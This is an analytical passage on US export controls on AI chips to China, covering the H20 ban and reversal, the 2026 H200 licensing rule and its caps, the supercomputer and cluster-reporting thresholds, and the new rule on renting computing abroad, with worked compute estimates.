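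The H20's advantage at rollouts came from its price. An H800 cost 2.85 times as much to rent, so each H20 must have been about 5% slower than an H800, even though it has only 15% of the H800's total processing performance (TPP). In the training step, each H800 did the work of almost nine H20s, which is more than would be expected from their TPP ratings. A developer with some good training chips could therefore add H20s for rollouts and keep the better chips for the training step.

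Inference is also used to generate synthetic data. In the earlier example of distillation, generating the data took more than twice as many operations as training the new model on it. This work suits weaker chips because it doesn't need one huge cluster. Each server, or small group of servers, can run its own copy of the model and generate text without waiting for the others. Somala thinks this is an advantage for China, where many chips sit in small, scattered clusters of little use for a large training run. He also expects developers to run growing numbers of AI agents that design and carry out research, so inference capacity would directly affect the pace of progress.

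A training-compute threshold captures only part of this. The EU counts the compute used to generate rollouts and private synthetic data, but memory-bound chips perform few operations per hour. At Liu's 12% of peak 8-bit speed, 10,000 H20s would perform 3.1 × 10²⁴ operations in 100 days. At 40% utilisation, they would cross the EU's threshold in that time.

### Sales, ban and reversal

Chinese companies weren't keen on the H20 at first, according to heise's *Nvidia faces billions in costs due to new US rules*. Tom's Hardware put the H20's early price at $12,000 to $15,000, below the roughly $17,000 buyers were paying for Huawei's Ascend 910B. Even so, Nvidia made over a million H20s in 2024, according to a SemiAnalysis estimate that Somala cites, and most probably went to China. Orders jumped in early 2025, when DeepSeek's models became popular and buyers expected the new Trump administration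 to restrict the chip.

On 9 April 2025, the US government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to send H20s to China and other countries under a US arms embargo, or to companies based there. Heim described such a letter as a much quicker tool than a new regulation. Nvidia's securities filing shows that the requirement also covered any other chip that achieved the H20's "memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". The government's stated reason was the risk that the chips would end up in a supercomputer, a use that a separate rule restricts. Fortune (2025) reported that AMD's comparable chip, the MI308, also needed a licence.

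The government had thus applied a bandwidth test to chips that passed the TPP test. The bandwidth test could only work alongside the TPP test, because on its own it would have allowed the H800, which has slower memory and links than the H20. Exporters also had to guess what "combination" meant for a chip slightly below the H20 on both measures.

Nvidia sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s in the quarter that ended on 27 April, or about 380,000 chips at $12,000 each. It also took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold chips and supplies it had agreed to buy (Nvidia, 2025).

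On 15 July, Nvidia announced that sales could resume. Wu reads the reversal as part of a trade bargain. In the June talks, China had signalled that it would ease exports of rare earths, metals that electronics manufacturers need, and the United States relaxed its limits on chip-design software around the time it cleared the H20. In August, President Trump said that, as a further condition, he had asked Nvidia for 20% of its revenue from the sales and that the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had bargained him down to 15%. Trump called the H20 obsolete and said Huawei already made a similar chip.

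A revenue share gives the government part of the money from each sale, but the buyer still gets a chip with the same memory and computing performance.

The Chinese government then discouraged Chinese companies from buying H20s. Leicht's *A Strategic Case for H20 Chip Exports* mentions official warnings against using the H20 and a ban on Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000D, and attributes both to shifts in US policy. Chinese companies kept using the H20s they had, and in August 2026 LMSYS described the chip as still widely deployed.

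### The case for a ban

IFP and Somala both wanted the government to ban the H20, and Heim thought the April restriction was a success. They mainly argued that reasoning models, reinforcement learning and synthetic data have made inference part of building advanced AI, while the controls were written when large training runs mattered most. Heim added that a rule aimed only at training large systems is hard to write precisely, because the methods keep changing. The same H20 was more useful to a developer in 2025 than when Nvidia designed it.

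They also argue that China can't easily replace the H20. Heim said that no Chinese chip had memory as good as the H20's. Huawei's Ascend 910C came closest, at 3.2 terabytes per second, but since December 2024 Huawei hasn't been allowed to buy the memory stacks that chip uses. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, also identified memory as the bottleneck in Huawei's production. Yet Chinese companies could still import memory stacks by buying H20s, which contain six each.

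Heim thought the number of chips mattered more than their quality. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had said that Huawei could make 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while some forecasts put Nvidia's H20 sales at a million, five times as many. The Huawei estimate is uncertain. McGuire's more generous figure was 800,000, but even then a million H20s would have more than doubled the supply.

IFP's argument about manufacturing capacity is weaker. IFP argued that Nvidia could sell every chip it made, so each H20 took the place of a better chip for an American or allied buyer. That may be true of future production, but Nvidia's $4.5 billion charge suggests that it couldn't easily repurpose the H20s and parts it already had.

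Another objection is that a ban would come too late. Somala estimates that a chip one generation old can deliver 60–70% of a current chip's inference performance, and China has large stocks of A100s, A800s, H800s and H20s. He concludes that the government should act sooner, because every chip delivered will stay useful for inference for years. This supports an early ban, but it also means that a ban would have little effect on China's capacity for the first year or two.

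In *Whack-a-Chip*, Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) doubt that controls on hardware can work at all. They cite Tencent's use of H20s for its Hunyuan-Large model as an example of how more efficient software has eroded the advantage that controls gave the United States. Somala calculates that if China had one-fifteenth as much hardware as the United States but ran its models 30 times as efficiently, it could do twice as much inference. But DeepSeek publishes many of its methods, so American companies can use them too, and once both sides have the same software, the side with more chips can again do more inference.

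### The case for selling

Leicht gives what he considers the best argument for exports, though he is not sure he accepts it. American policy, he writes, aimed to stop China from developing the most advanced AI, and officials repeatedly denied that they wanted to hold back its economy. China adapted by planning to use AI throughout its economy, which requires a lot of inference but few of the best training chips. A ban on inference chips would directly threaten that plan, and China might respond with sabotage, tighter limits on rare earths, or a secretive state-run AI programme. If the United States is already ahead, it has little reason to provoke such a response.

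This argument depends on a distinction between training and deployment, but the H20 can be used for both. Leicht admits that the distinction has blurred, but maintains that a country with only H20s couldn't build a competitive frontier model. That is probably right about cost and speed, but Chinese companies also have other chips, and the *AReaL-Hex* experiment shows how much H20s can add to a cluster of better chips. A company that has been using H800s or smuggled H100s to answer customers' questions can also move that work to H20s and free the better chips for training.

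Some supporters of controls conclude that the United States should limit China's total computing power, whatever the chips are used for. Leicht replies that such a limit would hold back China's whole economy, since both governments expect AI to drive growth, and that China would see the policy as far broader than the original. He is right that it would be a different policy, but BIS has since moved in that direction. Its 2026 statement of aims covers running advanced models as well as training them.

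One compromise is to rent H20s to Chinese companies from data centres abroad. Nvidia would still earn money, and the United States could cut off access in a crisis. Leicht likes the idea but doubts it would reassure Beijing, because of the possible cutoff.

He thinks the strongest objection to H20 exports to China is that they work against the administration's own goal of having other countries build their AI on American chips. China can offer those countries an alternative only if it has Huawei chips to spare, and every H20 it imports frees a Huawei chip for export. This assumes that Huawei's chips can replace H20s in China and that foreign buyers want them. Neither assumption seems far-fetched for inference.

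Nvidia's own argument is about market share. Huang has said that the controls cut the company's share of the Chinese market from 95% to 50%, leaving the rest to Chinese rivals. In April 2026 he told an interviewer that conceding the market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Jordan Schneider, host of ChinaTalk, pointed out that Nvidia had never published the figures behind these percentages. The controls may also have shrunk the market, in which case Huawei could have gained a large share without selling many chips.

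Lutnick put the same idea more bluntly when he spoke of getting China addicted to American technology. The dependence would be mostly on software. Wu says over four million developers use CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. Moving their work to Huawei's less mature equivalent takes time and money. Chinese companies also have less reason to help Huawei improve while they buy Nvidia chips. Leicht finds this argument fairly persuasive, because today's inference may be worth less to China than an early start on combining its own chips and software.

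Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry who was also on the podcast, asked how addicted to American chips China would be willing to become. Heim replied that Chinese companies were already buying Huawei chips alongside H20s because they didn't know when Washington would cut them off again. Each reversal in American policy gave them another reason to buy from Huawei. The Chinese government also restricted imports of the more powerful H200 after Washington approved that chip, and in November 2026 Nvidia said it was no longer shipping licensed Hopper-generation data-centre chips to China, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia didn't give a reason, but a strategy of keeping China dependent on American chips can't work if Beijing won't let companies import them.

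## Adding memory bandwidth and volume limits, the H200 case

When the argument over the H20 broke out in 2025, BIS already had a limit on memory bandwidth, but it applied only to memory sold separately from a processor.

### Memory sold on its own

BIS added this limit, 3A090.c, in December 2024. It covers HBM stacks with a memory bandwidth density (bandwidth divided by area) above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. The H20's six stacks have a combined bandwidth of 4,000 gigabytes per second, or about 667 each. A stack covers roughly 110 square millimetres, so its density is about 6, three times the limit.

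As with performance density, dividing by area means that a maker can't escape the limit by selling two half-size stacks instead of one.

News of the plan leaked almost six months before BIS adopted it, and Huawei used the time to stockpile about a year's supply, according to IFP. After that, Chinese companies could still get controlled memory stacks by buying H20s.

### Two ways to cover packaged memory

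In April 2025 IFP suggested two ways to close this gap and left the choice to BIS. BIS could control every data-centre AI chip packaged with memory that would need a licence on its own, or it could add memory bandwidth to the chip's rating, alongside TPP and performance density.

Controlling chips by the memory they contain would be simpler, because BIS could reuse its existing definitions and thresholds. It would also be hard to design around, since a maker would have to give up controlled memory altogether rather than trim the bandwidth a little. But most data-centre accelerators use HBM, so even a slow chip with one stack would need a licence, just as an H20 does. The rule would also miss chips that get their bandwidth from other memory, such as the graphics memory in gaming cards.

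A memory bandwidth limit could exempt weak chips and count every kind of memory. IFP's main argument for it is that BIS could easily set and update the limit. BIS would probably have to update it, because memory keeps getting faster and chipmakers would design chips just below the limit, as Nvidia did with earlier limits.

To stop a chip like the H20, the rules have to require a licence for any chip that exceeds either the bandwidth limit or the arithmetic limit. In January 2026 BIS added a bandwidth limit to its rules, but used it to decide which controlled chips should be easier to sell.

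### The January 2026 rule

President Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. Until then, an application to send such a chip to China faced a presumption of denial. BIS now reviews the application case by case if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its total DRAM bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

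DRAM is the type of memory used in HBM stacks and graphics memory. Total DRAM bandwidth covers all the DRAM a chip uses, whether or not it is in the same package. It excludes memory that the chip reaches through its links to other devices if the maker has already counted that traffic as interconnect bandwidth. The exporter has to report interconnect bandwidth, but the rule doesn't limit it.

The H200 is essentially an H100 with more and faster memory. It has 141 GB, which it reads at 4,800 gigabytes per second, and its TPP is the same as the H100's. AMD's MI325X performs about 1,307 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is

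1,307.4 × 16 ≈ 20,918.

The H200 is about 25% below both limits. The MI325X, with a memory bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second, is 8% below the bandwidth limit and only 0.4% below the TPP limit, so BIS probably chose the limits to include it.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth, GB/s | Licence for China under 3A090 | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Not needed | |
| H20 with twice the bandwidth (hypothetical) | 2,368 | 8,000 | Not needed | |
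| H100 | 15,832 | 3,350 | Needed | Case by case |
| H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Needed | Case by case |
| AMD MI325X | 20,918 | 6,000 | Needed | Case by case |
| H200 with faster memory (hypothetical) | 15,832 | 8,000 | Needed | Presumption of denial |
| B300 | about 56,000 | 8,000 | Needed | Presumption of denial |

To qualify for case-by-case review, a chip must be below the limits on both TPP and memory bandwidth. The rule joins the two limits with "and", but McGuire's *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China* joins them with "or", which would make the rule much looser. Nvidia could then combine the B300's processor with memory running at 6,400 gigabytes per second and get a case-by-case review for a chip with more than two and a half times the permitted TPP.

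The bandwidth limit matters only for chips that already need a licence, so even an H20 with twice the bandwidth would stay outside 3A090, and the January rule doesn't close the gap that IFP identified. The rule also made the policy somewhat inconsistent, because the government restricted the H20 for its bandwidth in 2025 and nine months later opened the way for a chip with 20% more bandwidth and nearly seven times the arithmetic speed.

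### Conditions on a sale

The easier review applies only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. Shipments from third countries and sales to Chinese companies' data centres abroad still face a presumption of denial. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia has to bring the chips to the United States before sending them to China.

This detour lets the government collect a tariff. The day after BIS released the rule, Trump put a 25% import tariff on the H200 and MI325X. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes the tariff as an export fee in effect and suggests that the detour may be a way around the constitutional ban on taxing exports. *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, from the think tank IAPS, estimates that the tariff could raise at most $6.75 billion and expresses doubt that it would survive a court challenge.

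An independent laboratory tests a sample from each shipment while the chips are in the United States. The laboratory must be headquartered there and have no financial stake in the sale. It checks that TPP, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and memory capacity don't exceed the figures in the application. For an ordinary 3A090 rating, BIS relies on the maker's published figures.

The exporter must also show that exports of the product to China and Macau will not exceed 50% of the amount shipped to customers for use in the United States since the product's launch. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) measures both amounts in aggregate TPP, but counting chips gives the same result because the chips are identical. A version made only for China, such as the H800, would have an allowance of zero because it would have no American sales. BIS's summary also limits the rule to chips that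 were on sale in the United States when the rule appeared, although the operative text doesn't repeat that condition.

To protect American buyers, the exporter must also certify that the sale won't delay any American order for its advanced chips. It must further certify that making the chips for China won't use factory capacity that would otherwise produce similar or better chips for American users.

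The remaining conditions concern the buyer. Military users, intelligence users and weapons programmes must not receive the chips or get remote access to them. The buyer must explain how it screens its customers and guards the building. The exporter must list any intended remote users that are in, or have a parent company in, China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela. If the buyer rents out computing, the exporter must verify that the buyer won't pass on model weights trained on the chips to anyone not named in the licence, unless BIS agrees. An export licence for a chip can therefore restrict who receives a model's weights, however many operations went into training it.

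Meeting all the conditions doesn't guarantee a licence, because BIS and the other agencies can still refuse.

### The administration's reasons and the objections

The Bureau of Industry and Security says the change is necessary to ensure the national security benefits of American leadership in AI, but doesn't explain how selling the H200 to China would help. It gives clearer reasons for the conditions, which are meant to keep China's advanced computing from overtaking America's and to protect the supply of chips for American users. Reuters reports that the decision followed a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive. Huang's market-share argument from the H20 debate also applies to the H200.

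McGuire calls the rule incoherent. If BIS enforces the conditions strictly, he argues, they will block most or all sales, and if it doesn't, the rule won't address the dangers that led to the controls. It is hard to see, for example, how an exporter could honestly promise under the supply conditions that a large Chinese order would take nothing from American customers. The H200 uses the same TSMC manufacturing process and packaging as Nvidia's better Blackwell chips, and CNAS cites TSMC's chief executive as saying that advanced capacity was about three times short of demand. SK Hynix and Micron, two of the main HBM makers, had already sold their entire 2026 output. But McGuire thinks the Commerce Department would find it nearly impossible to prove that an exporter's promise was knowingly false.

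An American company whose order is late can complain to BIS. IAPS points out that nobody has the same reason to report that factory capacity has been diverted, since foundries have no incentive to tell BIS how they allocate their capacity.

The conditions on buyers depend on conduct inside China, where BIS has little leverage. The most likely customers include Tencent, which the US Defense Department lists as a Chinese military company. CNAS doubts that a company like Alibaba would screen and report its customers against the Communist Party's wishes, and notes that Chinese law requires companies to help the military and security services. BIS could threaten to withhold future chips, but that won't deter a buyer that already has all it needs. CNAS suggests requiring chips to verify their location, which could reveal that someone had moved them but not who was using them remotely.

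These objections are much weaker against the performance limits and the 50% cap. The laboratory is in the United States, and the exporter knows how many chips it has sold. BIS can check both before anything leaves the country.

McGuire also objects to the quantity and to the precedent. He writes that the rule allows chips 13 times as powerful as before, a figure he apparently got by dividing 21,000 by 1,600, the lowest TPP in 3A090. The H200's TPP is 6.7 times that of the H20, which is a more useful comparison because Nvidia had been selling the H20. He estimates that a million H200s would add 250% to the AI computing that China could install in 2026 with only its own chips. If the government later applied the same formula to Nvidia's GB300, it might allow 2.5 million of them, which would add over 1,000% in 2027. He would rather ban all exports of AI chips to China.

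He is ambivalent about the restriction on Chinese data centres abroad. It stops Chinese cloud companies from using American chips to compete with American companies, but it also means that every H200 they buy will be in China, where they can use it for training and other sensitive work.

### What reached China in 2026

China was slow to accept the chips. In January, according to CNAS, Chinese customs officials had reportedly told agents that H200s couldn't enter the country, and the government had told technology companies to buy them only if necessary. Yet the companies had reportedly ordered two million, about twice McGuire's estimate of the cap.

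The US government approved around ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official responsible for export controls, told Congress on 14 July that "very few" shipments had taken place (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

Larger deliveries began that summer. By 19 August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). The US licences reportedly allowed each company up to 100,000, but most of those had to stay outside mainland China (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). Even so, Nvidia forecast no data-centre sales in China, Stan wrote at the end of August in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*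 (2026).

In November about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing hadn't approved large-scale imports, according to two people cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, as Morrison Foerster notes, so chips exported there should count towards the 50% cap even if no mainland company can use them.

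When Nvidia announced the halt in shipments on 17 November, its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper-generation products, the family that includes the H200, to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. These sales were about 2% of Nvidia's $107.6 billion data-centre revenue that quarter. Kress said Nvidia's forecast included no further sales of these products to China.

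Revenue of $2.4 billion is hard to reconcile with a stockpile of 600,000 H200s. IAPS's estimate of the tariff revenue implies a price of about $30,000 per chip. At that price, $2.4 billion buys 80,000 chips, and 600,000 would cost $18 billion. Nvidia may not yet have counted most of the stored chips as sold, or the stockpile figure may be too high. The deliveries fit 80,000 better, since Reuters reports that several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each.

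If about 80,000 chips reached users in China, that is less than a tenth of what the American cap would probably have allowed. China's import policy, rather than the cap, kept the number down in 2026.

### Whether the cap limits total capacity

The size of the cap depends on how many H200s American customers have bought, which Nvidia doesn't publish. CNAS starts from an estimate that Nvidia had sold two million worldwide and assumes that 85% went to the United States:

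2 million × 85% × 50% = 850,000.

McGuire assumes that all two million went to American customers and calculates a limit of one million. Adding AMD's MI325X brings CNAS's figure to about 890,000 H200-equivalents. If the government also approved the H100 and the other eligible chips, the total would be 2.3 million, because each product has its own allowance. CNAS estimates China's own production in 2026 at 390,000 H200-equivalents, but says the true number could be much higher.

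China's allowance also grows by one H200 for every two sold in the United States. IAPS expects this to add about 150,000 chips a quarter at first and then level off, while CNAS expects little growth because American customers have mostly moved on to newer chips. The allowance never shrinks because it counts every H200 shipped since launch, including those that American companies have retired.

Under the present performance limits, China would get far less than half as much American computing as the United States has, despite the 50% figure. Suppose American customers have bought 1.7 million H200s and, to pick a round number, 3 million B300s.

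| | Aggregate TPP in the US | China's allowance under the present limits | China's allowance if the B300 were eligible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 million H200s | 26.9 billion | 13.5 billion | 13.5 billion |
| 3 million B300s | 168 billion | 0 | 84 billion |
| Total | 194.9 billion | 13.5 billion | 97.5 billion |
| Share of the US total | | 7% | 50% |

If American customers buy another 3 million B300s the next year and no more H200s, China's share falls to under 4%. CNAS similarly argues that America's lead would widen if its computing kept tripling every year and exports to China stayed fixed. But if BIS raised the performance limits enough to include the B300, China's allowance would increase sevenfold without any change to the 50% rule. The allowance therefore depends mostly on the performance limits, which the administration can change at any time. The administration can also approve sales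 above the cap, because an application that doesn't meet the conditions faces only a presumption of denial.

China's total computing capacity is higher than the allowance, because the cap doesn't count chips made in China, smuggled chips or chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

The cap doesn't limit how many chips one company can use together, either. At 16 bits and 40% utilisation, 850,000 H200s could perform 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law, in about three and a half days if they could all work on the same training run. If ten companies split them equally, each would need about 34 days. A company with 10,000, the number ByteDance and Tencent each received, would need 292 days, the same as with H100s, because the calculation doesn't account for the H200's faster memory.

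## Setting limits on clusters and rented computing

The H200 cap limits how many chips China can import, but not how many one company can use together. Three US measures have set numerical thresholds for groups of chips. One restricts supercomputers in China, one would have required American companies to report very large clusters, and one, in force since 19 November 2026, restricts how much computing Chinese companies can rent abroad. The thresholds use different units, but all three can be converted into TPP, and then into the time a cluster at the threshold would need for a training run.

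### The supercomputer rule

BIS introduced the supercomputer rule in October 2022, together with the first chip thresholds (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). An exporter needs a licence for many chips and computers, including some that 3A090 does not cover, if it knows they will go into a supercomputer in China. BIS later extended the rule to Macau and the other countries under a US arms embargo.

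The rule defines a supercomputer as a system that fits within 41,600 cubic feet and can reach at least 100 petaflops in double precision (64-bit numbers) or 200 petaflops in single precision (32-bit numbers). A petaflop here means 10¹⁵ operations per second.

The number of chips needed to reach 200 petaflops depends on which speed is used, because Nvidia lists two that could count as 32-bit. One is for ordinary single precision, and the other is for TF32, a format Nvidia designed for AI. A program stores TF32 numbers in 32 bits, but the chip rounds them to 19 bits before multiplying, which leaves about three significant digits instead of seven. IFP used the TF32 speed to calculate that about 2,700 H20s would make a supercomputer. At the ordinary single-precision speed, it would take about 4,500.

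| | H20 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| TF32 operations per second (dense) | 74 trillion | 495 trillion |
| Chips needed for 200 petaflops | 2,703 | 404 |
| Ordinary 32-bit operations per second | 44 trillion | 67 trillion |
| Chips needed for 200 petaflops | 4,545 | 2,985 |
| 64-bit operations per second | 1 trillion | 67 trillion |
| Chips needed for 100 petaflops | 100,000 | 1,493 |

A compact cluster of 3,500 H20s is therefore a supercomputer at 259 petaflops if TF32 counts, and an unregulated computer at 154 petaflops if it doesn't. The choice matters more for the H100. The limit is 404 chips if TF32 counts and 1,493 if it doesn't, because the cluster then reaches the 64-bit threshold first.

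"Single precision" normally means the ordinary format, so an exporter's lawyer would have a good argument for the higher number of chips. The argument for TF32 is that Nvidia offers it as a substitute for single precision in AI programs, and that the rule was meant to cover computers good at AI. IFP used the stricter reading, and its suspicion about Tencent depends on that reading. At 40% utilisation, a cluster of 4,545 H20s would have trained Hunyuan-Large in 150 days instead of 253. That is still slow, but a company short of chips might accept it, so the case that Tencent had broken the limit is weaker than IFP suggests.

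Both chips run TF32 at half their 16-bit speed, so 200 petaflops of TF32 corresponds to 400 petaflops at 16 bits. In TPP, that is

400,000 trillion × 16 = 6.4 million,

whichever chip the cluster uses. On the ordinary reading, the limit is 10.8 million TPP for H20s and 23.6 million for H100s. This difference comes from how the two chips divide their silicon between number formats, and has little to do with how well they train models. Developers do most of their training in 16-bit and 8-bit numbers, so Nvidia could reduce a chip's 32-bit and 64-bit speed, and raise the number of chips allowed, without making it much worse for AI. TPP avoids this problem because it uses the format that gives the highest result.

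The limit on volume is also odd. It makes the rule a test of a cluster's speed per cubic foot, much like performance density for a single chip. The volume is a little less than half that of an Olympic swimming pool. Ten thousand H20s perform 740 petaflops in TF32, so on a literal reading an operator could stay under the limit by spreading them evenly over more than 154,000 cubic feet. A hall 16 feet high and 100 feet on each side would be enough. A signal takes less than a fifth of a microsecond to travel 100 feet through optical fibre, so the extra space would affect the operator's rent and cabling costs more than training speed.

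### Reporting very large clusters

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023, set a much higher threshold and only required reporting. A company that acquired, developed or owned a cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations per second had to tell the federal government about the cluster's existence, location and computing power. The rule applied only if the machines were in one data centre and connected by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second.

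A cluster at the limit of 10²⁰ operations per second would need about 101,000 H100s running at 16 bits. At 40% utilisation, it could train a model at the order's reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations in 29 days, so the two thresholds fit together reasonably well.

But the order didn't specify a bit length. At 8 bits, about 50,500 H100s would reach the threshold, or about 25,300 using Nvidia's "with sparsity" figure. In September 2024 BIS proposed to resolve part of this ambiguity by counting speed without sparsity. It also proposed to raise the network speed threshold to 300 gigabits per second and to collect reports every quarter. Many A100 clusters used 200-gigabit links, which were fast enough to count under the order but too slow to count under the proposal, however many chips the cluster had.

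The proposal covered integer as well as floating-point operations but still left the bit length open, so whether a cluster exceeded the limit could depend on the bit length used. In the same month, Elon Musk announced that his company xAI had a cluster of 100,000 H100s. It could perform 9.9 × 10¹⁹ operations per second at 16 bits, 1% below the limit, and almost twice the limit at 8 bits. President Trump revoked the order before BIS finalized the proposal.

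### Why renting was outside the rules

The supercomputer rule applies to computers in China and other embargoed countries. A Chinese company could avoid both this rule and the chip thresholds by renting computing from a data centre in another country, because the chips never went to China and the company never owned them.

In January 2009, BIS advised that a company providing computing power over a network was not exporting anything covered by BIS's regulations, and it repeated this advice in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Wiley concludes that until November 2026, US export controls didn't stop data centres from serving customers in countries that could not import the chips themselves.

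Chinese companies faced stricter rules on owning chips abroad than on renting them. In guidance of 31 May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters that they needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another embargoed country, wherever the chips were going. So a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia could buy an H100 only from a licensed seller, but could rent thousands of them from a Malaysian company.

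The new rule narrows this gap. An exporter needs a licence to ship a chip covered by 3A090, or a computer covered by 4A090, if it knows that the chip or computer will be used in a data centre that provides embargoed companies with more than 12 million aggregate TPP. Renting out less than that still doesn't require a licence under this test. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) describes the rule as treating remote access as an export, but legally the licence requirement applies to shipping the hardware.

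### What 12 million TPP can do

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the limit corresponds to

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips.

At 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation, these chips together perform 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. They would need about 386 days to reach 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold, and more than ten years to reach 10²⁶.

| Limit on a cluster | Aggregate TPP | H100s | Time to 10²⁵ | Time to 10²⁶ |
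|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supercomputer rule, TF32 reading | 6.4 million | 404 | 723 days | 20 years |
| Remote-access rule | 12 million | 758 | 386 days | 10.6 years |
| Supercomputer rule, ordinary reading | 23.6 million | 1,493 | 196 days | 5.4 years |
| Executive Order 14110, 16-bit | 1.6 billion | 101,000 | 3 days | 29 days |

BIS says the limit is meant to stop embargoed countries' companies from renting enough computing power to train or run advanced models. For training, 12 million TPP, or about 758 H100s, is a cautious limit, because a company would need far more to compete with the leading developers. The limit also allows smaller jobs. A cluster at the limit could pre-train DeepSeek-V3 in about four months and repeat its post-training in under seven hours.

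The limit is generous for running models. If one copy of an advanced model takes a few dozen chips, 758 H100s can run about 20 copies. If two-thirds of the servers generated answers at the speed LMSYS measured for a DeepSeek model on H100s and the rest processed prompts, they would produce about 120 billion tokens a day. To keep a Chinese company from running an advanced model at all, the limit would have to be a few dozen chips, which would also cover a great many ordinary cloud customers.

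The number of chips needed to reach the limit also depends on the chip model. About 214 of Nvidia's B300s, or roughly three of its 72-chip racks, reach 12 million TPP. Those 214 chips are slower at 16-bit training than 758 H100s, because the B300's rating comes from its speed at 4 bits. Each B300 performs about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so a cluster of 214 would need about 600 days to reach 10²⁵ operations. A customer who needs 16-bit arithmetic can therefore do more under the limit with older chips.

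Like the chip thresholds, the limit is fixed. If the fastest chip's TPP doubles every 1.43 years, as 16-bit speed has on Nvidia's data-centre chips, about 19 of the fastest chips will reach 12 million TPP in five years. By then, a provider might need a licence to rent three servers to a Chinese university.

### Whose computing counts

Morrison Foerster identify the threshold and the way computing is added up as key issues for companies to raise with BIS. One question is whether the 12 million TPP threshold applies to each customer or to all of a data centre's embargoed customers together. BIS's description of the rule refers in one place to access for "an entity" and in another to computing for "companies". If ten unrelated Chinese companies each rent 100 H100s from the same data centre, each has about 1.6 million TPP, but together they have 15.8 million. The data centre may need a licence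 only if the threshold applies to their combined total.

Adding up the computing rented by all of a provider's customers would be harsh on small customers, because whether the provider needed a licence would depend on who else rented there. But if each customer were counted separately, a large one could rent through several small companies to stay under the limit, at least if the provider didn't recognise them as parts of one group.

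The rule adds up computing across "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster summarizes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A cloud company that gives a Chinese customer 400 H100s in Johor and 400 in Jakarta, and moves the customer's work between them, provides 12.7 million TPP. If the two sites are independent, each provides only 6.3 million.

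The law firm suggests that operators with several sites consider whether to separate the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest. Separation could also help a customer stay under the limit. For example, ten independent data centres could each rent 757 H100s to the same company, giving it 120 million TPP in total.

The linking test makes technical sense for training, because a company that wants to combine ten sites for one run needs a fast connection between them, and that connection would probably make them count as linked. Inference doesn't need such a connection, so ten separate sites, each at the limit, could generate 14.8 trillion tokens in about 12 days, by the same estimate as above. DeepSeek used that many tokens to train V3.

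### When the customer changes

Export controls normally apply when goods cross a border, but a data centre can take on a Chinese customer years after it bought its chips. The rule deals with this through in-country transfers, which in US export law include a change in an item's use, even if the item stays in the same building.

Suppose a data centre in Norway buys 2,000 H100s to serve European hospitals. A Chinese games company then rents 500 of them, and nobody needs a licence because 500 H100s have an aggregate TPP of 7.9 million. If the games company wants to rent another 300, the total would rise to 12.7 million, so the data centre must get a licence first. BIS puts this duty on the owner, the operator or whoever else makes the transfer. According to Morrison Foerster, the duty applies whether or not that company took part in the original sale. A foreign company can't avoid the licence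 requirement by building American chips into its own servers, because the exemption for foreign products with a small share of American parts doesn't apply.

Data centres that were over the limit before the rule appeared must get a licence within 90 days to continue, or they face "future export restrictions", in the words of the rule. According to AIAIAI.FYI, the deadline is 17 February 2027. Shipments on their way on 19 November have until 21 December to arrive.

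Morrison Foerster describes some of the rule's claims about the legal status of earlier deployments as significant but contestable. A data centre operator might reasonably object, because BIS had said twice that renting out computing power was outside its regulations, and the operator may have signed multi-year contracts on that basis. But exempting every existing contract would have left the largest rentals in place. Tencent's reported lease of 100,000 chips from Oracle in Southeast Asia would be more than 13 times the limit even if each chip had a TPP of only 1,600, the lowest rating that 3A090 covers.

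Such a company could still get a licence, since BIS will review these applications case by case. This is another odd difference between renting and owning, because an application for the same chips in a Chinese company's own data centre abroad would face a stricter standard, a presumption of denial.

### What a provider must know

An exporter or data centre needs a licence only if it has "knowledge" of the restricted use. In US export law, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable. Officials can infer knowledge if a company deliberately avoided finding out, so a cloud company can't protect itself by never asking where its customers come from.

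BIS requires data centres, chip exporters and foreign foundries to investigate their customers thoroughly, including any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in embargoed countries or Macau. For a cloud company, that means finding out:

- where the customer and its ultimate parent company have their headquarters
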